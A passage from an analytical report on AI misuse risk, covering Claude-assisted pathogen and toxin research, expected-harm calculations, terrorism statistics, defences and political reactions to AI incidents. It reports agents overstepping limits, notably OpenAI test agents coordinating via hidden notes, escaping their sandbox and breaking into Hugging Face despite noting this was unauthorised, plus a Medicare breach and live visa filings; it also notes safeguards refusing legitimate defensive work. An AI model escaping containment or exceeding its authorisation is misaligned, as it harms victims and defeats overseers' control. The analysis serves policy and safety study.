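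| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox, resist the immune system | A customer of a resale service, for a state-associated laboratory | Wrote a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Venom toxins as a source of painkillers and other drugs | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Helped build a catalogue and software for designing new versions |
| Redesign of several toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Helped with the research and with progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague |

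All five kinds of research have peaceful uses. Scientists who know which changes make bird flu more dangerous can watch for them in wild birds, and several medicines began as poisons. The researchers' secrecy is also ambiguous. Some of them hid their location because Anthropic does not offer Claude where they live, and any chemist there would have had to do the same. The instruction to keep the toxins' identities vague is more suspicious, though a government laboratory could have ordinary reasons for it.

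Claude's help also varied a great deal. In the bird flu case, the filters on Anthropic's stronger models led the researcher to use its weakest ones, which the company judged gave mainly clerical help. In the smallpox-family case, a much newer model, Opus 5, drafted the hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The filters allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus. They also mostly allowed the two toxin projects, as Anthropic intended, because it had designed the filters to keep beginners away from known weapons with catastrophic potential.

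These cases are weak evidence that a lone attacker could cause a catastrophe. The scientists had laboratories and colleagues, and most had government backing. Anthropic does not treat the cases as a sign that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. They do show that safeguards designed for beginners do little to stop experts. A filter can detect a crude request for a weapon, but two virologists with opposite intentions may ask the same question. Anthropic also observes that users who openly state harmful intent are often not very sophisticated.

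Anthropic's assessment of its models has also changed. Tests showed that its 2025 models fell well short of giving a skilled person meaningful help with dangerous biological research. The company says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. It is uncertain how much they would help, and it has not shown that the help would be enough to make a weapon.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

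In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out what probably led to it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) does this for a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, describes two hypothetical scenarios, and makes nine falsifiable predictions. Its authors include the computer scientist Stephen Casper and Antonia Juelich, who interviewed former members of Boko Haram.

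In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an interview published by Harvard (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper counts a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds come from laws on frontier AI. An attack could meet them and still fall well within the moderate band, so correctly predicting the first major attack would not show that a catastrophe was near.

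Casper expects the attack to be biological, chemical or cyber, the kinds that AI companies and government testers worry about most. He also expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

A conventional attack would count against Casper's first expectation. If insurgents used a chatbot to plan an assault with guns and bombs that killed 60 people, the death toll would pass the threshold. Given how armed groups already use AI, this may well happen first, and outsiders could fail to learn that AI was involved. Among the three kinds of attack Casper names, cyber seems the most likely to come first, since criminals have already caused more than a billion dollars of damage without AI agents, but an attack by a gang that wanted only a ransom would not be terrorism.

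His second expectation is hard to test because, after a deadly attack, almost anyone would call the model's safeguards poor, since they had failed. A fair test would rate the safeguards beforehand, for instance with a public benchmark, and then check whether the attacker had used a model with a low score. The prediction would be refuted if the attacker had planned the attack on a closed model with a high score, or if the important help had come from specialised biological software rather than a general-purpose model.

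Investigators might also detect attackers' use of closed models but miss many cases involving open ones, whose makers have no records to search. Even a confirmed case of AI use would not by itself show that the AI helped the attacker much. Chat records in which a model repeatedly corrected the attacker's serious mistakes would be good evidence that it did, but records of a few general questions would not.

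### Which barrier is weakening fastest

The need for expert knowledge is weakening fastest. Models already beat most specialists on written troubleshooting questions, and they greatly improve novices' work on a computer. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can increasingly run some biological design software by themselves. This lets people use the software without knowing how to operate it, and lets experts test many more designs than they could by hand.

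The need for hands-on skill has held up better as a barrier, at least in the one large trial. That barrier could weaken abruptly if laboratories automate more of their work, because a person who controls a robot doesn't need the same manual skill. GovAI treats full automation as a future possibility, but notes early examples in which AI plans experiments and people carry them out.

Obtaining materials and testing depend least on information from a model, and world conditions such as war may matter more to them than AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* concludes that more wars other than direct conflicts between great powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, especially biological terrorism. A group that holds territory during a war can more easily run dangerous experiments than one hiding in a flat. The paper expresses much less confidence that AI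 will help separate groups cooperate in new ways, and reports no sign of this so far.

Experts disagree mainly about how much it matters to remove one barrier if the others remain. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to gradually help less capable people, but think the need for laboratories, materials and organisation will still stop most of them. Broekaert and Clarke likewise think AI makes the worst cases worse but the more likely ones only moderately worse. In May, the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, CTC Sentinel (2026), published the view that many of the feared threats are still hypothetical. Four months later Bergen, writing for the same centre, agreed that terrorists' past efforts had been crude and had killed few people, but argued that AI and synthetic biology could change that.

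They also disagree about how much we can learn from past failures. Carpenter and colleagues warn against what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of estimating future dangers only from those already seen. Aum's failure is good evidence about what a well-funded group could do in the 1990s without AI, but weaker evidence about what a group with the same money could do with a model that can explain each mistake. The warning can be taken too far, though, because someone who ignores the historical record can imagine a catastrophe from almost any technology.

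For now, a beginner working alone is very unlikely to cause a pandemic. The more worrying attacker is someone with a few years of biological training who lacks the team that such work used to require. AI could replace part of that team, and the person would already have some of the practical skill a chatbot can't teach. Such people are much rarer than angry novices but far more common than experts in dangerous viruses. No published trial of comparable size has tested how much AI helps people with this level of training in a laboratory.

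## What does the expected harm add up to, and can defences hold it there?

Fraudsters steal from people every day, while nobody is known to have started an epidemic with AI's help. Expected harm puts both dangers on one scale. It is the average harm per year over a very long run of years in which conditions stay the same. For each type of actor, it is the product of four numbers:

expected yearly harm = willing actors × share who try each year × chance of success × average damage per success

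Uplift is the difference between the result with AI and the result without it.

### Two worked examples

The inputs in this table are invented. They show how the formula behaves for a common crime and for a very rare one.

| Input | Extortion gangs, without AI | Extortion gangs, with AI | Epidemic plotters, without AI | Epidemic plotters, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing actors | 2,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 100 |
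| Share who try each year | 50% | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Average damage | $2 million | $2.5 million | 1 million deaths | 1 million deaths |
| Expected yearly harm | $200 million | $675 million | 200 deaths | 1,500 deaths |

AI uplift adds $475 million a year to the gangs' expected harm and 1,300 deaths a year to the plotters'. At the $13 million per death that American regulators use, the plotters' added harm comes to about $17 billion a year, or 36 times the gangs'.

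The gangs succeed 270 times a year with AI, so the damage in any one year will be fairly close to the average. The plotters make three attempts a year and succeed about once in 670 years. Someone who watched them for twenty years would have a 97% chance of seeing no deaths, and might reasonably conclude that there was no danger.

The plotters' result also depends on guesses that nobody can check. Police and insurers have records of extortion, but there is no record of successful epidemic plots to base a success rate on. If both chances of success were a hundred times smaller, the uplift would be 13 deaths a year instead of 1,300. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to this kind of calculation. They argue that a sound probability needs either a set of similar past events, as in car insurance,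 or a precise model, as in poker. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk have neither, and forecasters' numbers often differ by orders of magnitude.

They are right that nobody should quote the 1,300 deaths as a forecast, but the formula is still useful for identifying which input people disagree about. For example, two people may agree that an epidemic would kill a million people and disagree only about how many trained biologists would want to start one.

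### An attempt with real estimates

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies almost the same formula to nine kinds of cyberattack. It uses the number of attempts per attacker instead of the share who try, because a hacker can attack many times a year. For each kind of attack, it estimates yearly losses with little or no AI, and then if attackers had unrestricted use of the best models of 2025.

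Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. No single input explained most of the increase across the scenarios. Expected losses fell in the other two, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware against large companies. The estimators thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues suspect the fall is also partly due to how the estimators expressed their uncertainty.

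Nine human experts made those estimates for one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, and a language model playing several imaginary experts made them for the rest. The model also assessed the ransomware scenario, where the humans expected a much larger increase in losses than it did, in places more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The direction of the estimated change is more believable than its size, and the estimates concern AI models that are now more than a year old.

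They also split the chance of success across the steps of an attack, all of which have to work. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 60% chance at each, the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time. If AI raises every step to 80%, the attack succeeds 33% of the time, about four times as often. But if AI makes one step certain and leaves the other four at 60%, the attack succeeds only 13% of the time. This helps explain why people disagree so much about biological weapons. Those who expect AI to help a little with every step should expect a much larger increase in the chance of success than those who expect it to solve one step completely.

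Adding up the harm from each type of actor can also give too low a total. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that different harms from AI could make one another worse. For instance, a cyberattack that closes a hospital for a week would kill far more people during an epidemic than in an ordinary month. Bales aims only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible, and he deliberately leaves out the ways AI could help defenders. His argument is a good reason to treat a simple sum as incomplete, but he doesn't estimate how much to add.

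### Why the typical attack is a poor guide

The formula uses average damage, which is easy to misjudge when a few events are enormous. Terrorism is the best-studied example. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) examined about 9,100 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2006. The average attack killed between four and five people, but the largest, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749.

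They found that the larger attacks follow a power law, a common form of heavy-tailed distribution. The frequency of attacks that kill *x* people is proportional to *x* raised to the power of −α, so a lower exponent α means that very large attacks are less rare. For deaths, the exponent was 2.38.

Human height does not follow a power law, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if Americans' heights did follow one, with the same average, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

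With an exponent of 2.4, anyone can work out how often a serious attack becomes a very large one. The chance that an attack which kills at least 10 people kills at least *x* is:

(*x* ÷ 10)^−(α − 1)

The exponent drops by one because the formula adds up all sizes from *x* upwards. For 1,000 deaths, where the large band begins, the chance is 100^−1.4, which is about 0.16%, or one attack in 630. If 100 attacks a year killed at least 10 people each, one that killed 1,000 or more would happen about every six years, and about 85% of years would have none.

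The result is sensitive to the exponent. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) also found an exponent of about 2.4, but some of its fits gave 2.2. The table compares the two exponents for attacks that kill at least 10 people, assuming that the power law continues beyond the largest attack on record.

| | Exponent 2.4 | Exponent 2.2 |
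|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the median attack | 16 | 18 |
| Deaths in the average attack | 35 | 60 |
| Chance of at least 1,000 deaths | 0.16% | 0.4% |
| Share of all deaths caused by attacks that large | 16% | 40% |

The median death toll barely changes, but the average rises by about 70%. Roughly three-quarters of that increase comes from attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, which would not happen in most years. If AI had this effect on terrorism, the ordinary attacks in the news would therefore look much the same as before. It would take about 200 attacks of this size to tell the two exponents apart with reasonable confidence. Researchers have so far analysed about a dozen violent plots in which a chatbot helped, and most of those killed fewer than 10 people, if any.

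AI misuse can therefore do small to moderate harm in a typical year but more on average over the long run. Extortion gangs do about as much harm in a typical year as they do on average. People plotting epidemics cause no deaths in a typical year, so their average comes entirely from a disaster that may never have happened before.

### How far to trust the power law

Clauset and Woodard fitted the terrorism data with a power law and with two other curves whose tails eventually become thinner, and could not rule out either alternative. Depending on the curve, the chance of at least one attack on the scale of 11 September between 1968 and 2007 was between 11% and 35%. An attack of that size was therefore unusual but not extremely unlikely under any of the curves, even though 11 September killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest attack. The estimates differ much more for attacks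 larger than any on record, where there are no data to choose between the curves.

The evidence is thinnest for the weapons that cause the most worry. Clauset and colleagues found a power-law exponent of only 1.5 for chemical and biological attacks, counting injuries as well as deaths. Below an exponent of 2, a power law without an upper limit has no finite average, so the average of the recorded attacks tends to keep rising as more of them happen. But the estimate rests on just 19 attacks, and the casualty figure used for the largest, the Tokyo sarin attack, was too high. With so little reliable data, the estimate is a poor basis for a forecast.

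Forecasts based on past data are also reliable only if the future resembles the past. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives the example of using the historical record in 1864 to predict how many American presidents would be killed in office over the next forty years. The prediction would have been none, but assassins killed Lincoln the following year, and later Garfield and McKinley.

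Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19% to 46% chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September between 2012 and 2021 if the world continued to have about 2,000 deadly attacks a year. None happened, which fits that forecast but is only weak evidence for it. With 400 attacks a year, the chance fell to between 4% and 12%. If small and large attacks come from the same process, whatever prevents ordinary attacks also makes a very large one less likely. That should hold for bombs and guns, but hardly for an epidemic, which someone with no interest in ordinary terrorism could start.

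### Avoid, defend, remedy

Society can lower all four inputs without changing the AI models themselves. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, just as climate policy distinguishes adapting to a warmer world from cutting carbon emissions. They divide it into avoiding harmful use, defending against it, and remedying the damage, which roughly match the formula's inputs.

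| Measure | Input it lowers | Against phishing | Against attacks on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Willing actors and the share who try | Make staff contact details harder to find | Help other countries to trace and prosecute attackers |
| Defend | Chance of success | Train staff, and let very few people open sensitive files | Use AI to find and repair flaws |
| Remedy | Average damage | Keep some false documents among the real ones | Give hospitals backup power, and practise restarting the grid |

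In the invented example, AI raised the expected harm from the gangs from $200 million to $675 million. If better security then cut their chance of success from 15% to 8%, and faster recovery cut the average damage from $2.5 million to $1.5 million, the total would fall to $216 million. That is close to the original $200 million, despite 1,000 more gang members and 800 more attempts a year. Those reductions are 40% or more in both inputs, and defenders would have to keep improving as the models did to hold the total there.

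Remedies matter most in rare attacks that could kill many people, but they are easy to neglect because they look like an admission of defeat. A faster vaccine might save most of the people a plotter meant to kill, even if it did nothing to stop him. Halving the deaths in the epidemic example would save an average of 750 lives a year without anyone having to identify the plotters.

### Keeping the best models back

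Developers and governments can also limit who gets the most capable models. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was restricting a new model at the request of the Trump administration. Hours later, Anthropic announced that it had the administration's approval for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model.

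On 1 September OpenAI did something similar with Astra, the first model it had rated a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its own rules. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that the company planned a broad release but kept the strongest hacking features for a small group of testers. OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction would stop some businesses and public agencies from using Astra to repair their own systems. It also warned that its safeguards might interrupt harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security.

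Restricted release lowers attackers' chance of success only until open-weight models reach the same level, usually some months later, and the delay matters only if defenders use it. In AISI's tests, neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor the closed model it matched could complete the hardest of the new networks, so people who rely on open models still lack some abilities.

The barrier also gets harder to maintain as more organisations can build capable models. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule covering every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually apply to small firms and perhaps private individuals. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend both staged release and adaptation, and treat staged release as a way to gain time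 to adapt.

### Defences away from the model

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, because harm usually depends on context that the model lacks. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords. To avoid helping the thief, it would have to refuse all such requests, which would make it useless to honest businesses. An attacker can also hide the purpose by splitting up the work, as the Yemeni rocket builders did.

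They would put defences at the points an attack must pass through. Email filters can catch phishing messages whoever wrote them, browsers can block fake websites, and operating systems can limit what an intruder can reach. Against biological weapons, they recommend controls on dangerous materials and equipment, which apply equally whether a plotter learned from a chatbot or a textbook. They accept that training a model to refuse harmful requests can deter casual attackers.

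Narayanan and Kapoor also think trying to keep powerful AI in few hands makes society more fragile. If thousands of products depend on one company's model, a weakness in that model exposes all of them, much as worms once spread through the many computers running Windows. Anyone who relied on keeping a model secret would also be badly prepared if someone stole it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, by which they mean preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can rule out.

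Their argument is strong for phishing and most fraud, where the victim's bank or email provider can intervene and a single failure does limited harm. It is weaker where one failure could kill a great many people. Controls on materials have worked well so far, partly because few people knew enough to try to get past them. If AI gives that knowledge to more people, the same controls will have to stop more attempts, and a supplier that misses one in a thousand will let more through. A filter that blocks some requests for help with a biological weapon is then useful even if it fails often, because it reduces the number of attempts that reach the supplier.

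They also expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. The wave of critical vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed in October 2026 suggests that defenders were finding flaws, but repairs have lagged well behind. Lambert mentions a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month, but he cautions that crypto companies have always suffered large thefts, so an incident at one is a poor sign of new harm.

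### Who gets the defences

A six-month delay before attackers get an open-weight model that can find a serious flaw helps some institutions more than others. A bank that can repair the flaw in one month finishes five months before attackers get the model, while a clinic that takes nine months is exposed for three. Rich institutions are also more likely to be among the first customers for a restricted model. When the American government helps to choose those customers, a hospital in Lagos is unlikely to get early access.

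Bernardi and colleagues say that adaptation depends on an institution's money, technical skill and ability to coordinate with others. Even rich countries can be slow to adapt. They took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and they have much less time to adapt to AI.

Better security can lose much of its benefit if only some organisations adopt it. Suppose 80% of organisations improve their security enough to cut a gang's chance of success from 15% to 3%, while the other 20% change nothing. Gangs' average success rate falls to 5.4% if they keep choosing targets at random, but stays at 15% if they move all their attacks to the organisations that changed nothing.

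The dollar losses would probably still fall, because a small clinic has less to steal than a bank. The clinic's patients could be worse off than before, since all the gangs would now be attacking places like it. Free automatic security updates, and AI tools that maintain a small organisation's systems without specialist staff, would help more here than another improvement to the bank's security. Some of this is already technically possible, but it needs funding.

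The same inequality matters even more for disease, because an epidemic that starts in a country with few laboratories can spread for weeks before anyone identifies it, and then reach countries with many. Rich countries that pay for detection abroad are therefore partly protecting themselves. Detection would also catch natural outbreaks, so governments could justify the cost without agreeing on how likely an attack is. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies like this, which help even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They also note the long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics.

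## What political reactions do misuse incidents produce?

Governments spend a great deal on preventing terrorism and little on preventing pandemics, even though pandemics have killed millions of people and terrorism far fewer. They react just as unevenly to AI. Fraudsters who use AI steal from many people but rarely cause a scandal. In July 2026, however, lawmakers announced a bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken into another company, although the agents had injured nobody.

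### Focusing events and dread

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents changed American policy. He called the most important events "focusing events". They are sudden and uncommon, and they do harm or reveal that worse harm is possible. The harm falls on one place or group, and the public learns of the event at the same time as politicians, who therefore can't deal with it quietly. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed a law the next year. Birkland also found that an event has more effect when organised groups are ready to use it.

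Fraud with AI fails most of these tests. It is spread over many days and places. The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, one at a time and from all over the country, and many other victims were too ashamed to complain.

*Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, reports that two qualities explained much of how the public judged dozens of hazards. One was dread, which is high for dangers that seem uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic. The other was how new and poorly understood the danger seemed. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, even if it killed few people in a typical year.

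Slovic also argued that people treat some accidents as signals. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no identifiable deaths, but many Americans concluded that the industry did not control its technology, and regulators became much stricter. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that some AI security experts had long thought governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI".

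The reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows that security spending can be far out of proportion to the number of victims. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), political scientist John Mueller and engineer Mark Stewart estimated that the United States had spent over $1 trillion more on domestic security in the following decade than it would have otherwise. By the end of the decade, the extra spending was about $75 billion a year. American regulators now value preventing a death at $13 million, so spending on that scale would have to save about 5,800 lives a year to be worth the money. That is nearly twice the toll of 11 September and far more than the 57 people terrorists killed in all Western countries in 2025.

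That comparison leaves out damage to buildings and businesses, and the death toll may be low partly because the security works. Mueller and Stewart allowed for both and calculated that the spending would pay for itself only if it stopped 1,667 attacks a year, more than four a day, like the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010.

Because the harm from attacks is heavy-tailed, the spending could be worth its cost if it prevented just one $5 trillion catastrophe every 50 years, which would save an average of $100 billion a year. But an attack would probably have to be nuclear or biological to do that much damage, and airport screening does very little to stop an epidemic. A focusing event can therefore lead a government to spend a defensible amount on the wrong defences, because officials prepare for the attack they have just seen.

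### From school deepfakes to a federal law

The most complete chain from misuse to legislation began in October 2023, when pupils at schools in Texas and New Jersey made fake nude pictures of girls they knew. Two of the girls, both 14, and their mothers began lobbying politicians. In January 2024 fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew over 45 million views. Senators from both parties introduced the Take It Down Act that June. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it in May, 19 months after the events at the two schools. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and sets the 48-hour deadline for platforms to remove them.

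More laws may follow. In July 2024 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, but the House never voted on it. The Senate passed it again in January 2026, while the use of Grok to undress women in photos was in the news. Victims could claim up to $250,000, according to Legisletter's *AI Regulation*.

These cases involved far fewer people than fraud does, but voters could picture each victim as their own daughter, and families were willing to speak in public. The bill was also easy to support. Fraud was already illegal, but federal law had a gap on fake nudes, and closing it cost AI developers almost nothing. The main objection came from free-speech groups, who feared that platforms would delete lawful material to meet the deadline.

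### Lawsuits over children, and demands over terrorism

Harm to children has led to lawsuits more than to federal law. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on the app Character.AI, and his mother sued the company that October. A 16-year-old in California killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. A parent of each boy testified to a Senate committee in September 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month. Florida and eight other states sued OpenAI in June and October 2026.

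States could act without waiting for Congress because their attorneys general already enforce consumer protection laws. Most attorneys general are elected, and protecting children from a large company is popular with voters of both parties. A lawsuit takes years to decide, but it can force a company to hand over internal documents that no legislator has seen.

Terrorism tests have led to much less political action. Tech Against Terrorism released its benchmark in July 2026, and on 18 November GAO published a report on the attack plans it got from chatbots. The report led to demands in Congress, but no law had followed by early December.

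Two and a half weeks is too little time to judge the response, but the tests lack most of what makes a focusing event. They inspire dread, but nobody died, so there are no grieving families to testify. The report also came out in a week when Washington was preoccupied with outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. Officials found no cyberattack behind the outages, according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, but the disruption had already increased people's fears about AI. Outages that people had noticed themselves probably raised those fears more than a report on what chatbots might help someone do.

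### The break-in at Hugging Face

The AI incident that has alarmed American politicians most was an accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a detailed account.

The agents were taking a hacking test, ExploitGym, in which an AI must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but during training in May some had begun leaving notes for one another in a system that OpenAI used to install software, and had found that they could reach the internet through it. OpenAI rebuilt the system in early July after the agents' activity crashed it, but its security leaders did not realise what the notes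 meant. By 8 July the agents could again leave notes for one another and reach the internet.

They then went looking for the answers to the test. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and shared them with the others. Over the next two days the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and took some private data and more credentials. Some noted in their written reasoning that this was probably unauthorised, but carried on. Most already had the codes they needed but wrongly believed the test would also check how they had got them, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

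Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The damage was limited, and Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the public models on its site, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

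OpenAI called the Hugging Face hack a "warning shot", a harmful event short of catastrophe that could prompt action against a larger danger. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee summoned the company to a briefing, and fifteen Republican attorneys general told it to preserve its records. California sued on 16 November, asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risks it took (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that every major AI company faces the same problem. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

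### Medicare, and the hacks that few politicians noticed

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not hear about it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said at the time that nobody's personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

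On 10 November he called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and his government announced a dedicated AI regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator would be able to penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The government also accepted advice to consider a new "failure to prevent" crime for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. OpenAI's three months of silence probably angered the government more than the break-in did.

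Earlier attacks that people deliberately carried out with AI did more damage than the Hugging Face break-in but drew much less reaction. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (Digital Spirits, August 2026), an essay on AI policy, compares the break-in with those attacks.

| Incident | Cause | Known damage | Official reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-backed campaign, 2025 | Misuse | A few successful break-ins among about 30 targets | One congressional hearing, shared with other topics |
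| Hacking of nine Mexican agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | Misuse | Hundreds of millions of records stolen, including those of domestic violence victims | Almost none in Washington |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Accident | No known access to personal information | Plans for a regulator and new criminal laws |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Accident | Some private data and credentials stolen | Letters, a lawsuit, and new attention for several bills |

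The attacker in the Mexican case used both Claude and ChatGPT, and AI did about three-quarters of the work. The targets included the tax and election authorities. In a related attack on a city water company, Claude identified the systems that control the physical equipment and planned a way into them, although the attacker had not set out to reach them.

Digital Spirits suggests that the July incident got more attention partly because it made a good story and partly because OpenAI itself stressed its seriousness, whereas small security firms published the details of the Mexican case. Publicity from the developer is not enough by itself, since Anthropic prominently publicised the Chinese campaign and it made newspaper front pages, yet there was little political reaction. The victims' nationality probably mattered too, because American politicians have little reason to hold hearings about Mexican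 tax records.

Who politicians could blame may have mattered even more. After an ordinary hack, the obvious response is for police to catch the hacker under existing laws. When an AI system breaks in by itself, the only party to blame is the company that built it, which is easy to find and has a great deal of money and a famous chief executive. The accident also scores much higher on Slovic's second quality, because agents that organise themselves into a "swarm" are new and people understand them less well than thieves.

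A strong reaction to a small accident can be reasonable. The Mexican hack only confirmed that criminals steal data, but the Hugging Face break-in was evidence about how later, more capable agents might behave. The damage those agents could do is a better guide to how much governments should care than the data lost in July.

Politicians can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Hugging Face's chief executive told Kahn and Forlini that his company had needed an unrestricted open model to investigate the attack, because closed models refused requests that looked like hacking. The company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Robert Trager of Oxford University thought governments were more likely to restrict such models than to encourage them.

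### The bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face break-in. But Virtualization & Cloud Review found that their draft was dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside the companies knew of the incident. Moran had introduced his AI Incident Reporting Act even earlier, on 25 June. The accident therefore drew attention to bills that were already written, much as the Exxon Valdez spill did for proposals on oil spills.

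| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Keep the ability to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems | Report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days | 7 days |
| Government's role | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | Commerce must tell Congress of the most serious incidents within 48 hours |
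| Status | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026 | Sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June 2026 |

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) describes the reporting rules, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists the bill's committee. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the kill switch bill would apply to systems that cost over $100 million to train and, if a company sells access to them, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Anyone who defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

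The Kill Switch Act would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, the accident that made the bill famous. The bill excludes incidents that happen during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began in a test, and an unreleased model did most of it. The bill would also do little about most misuse, because a fraudster's chatbot works as its user intends, and no company can shut down an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The Incident Reporting Act is more relevant to misuse, because a model's ability to help with an attack could count as a dangerous capability.

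Neither bill had become law by early December. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That month, Republican senator Rand Paul blocked a similar shutdown bill from fellow Republican John Kennedy, according to Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*. Bill Gates has also criticised the idea, arguing that no AI can yet seize computers and resist being switched off, and that Congress should require monitoring instead.

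Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends in early January. If it isn't, he will have to reintroduce it, though his chances should be better because Democrats won both chambers in November and chose him for their fourth-highest post in the House. Trump could still veto it. Much of the argument in Congress is now about whether a federal law should replace the states' own AI laws, and incidents such as hacks and deepfakes will not settle that question.

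The White House has moved faster. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website when a practice form failed to load. A White House task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and three agencies published voluntary guidance, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The guidance distinguishes a model that breaks its limits by itself from one that an outsider has manipulated. If companies report the two separately, it will be easier to tell which is more common.

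### What worries the public

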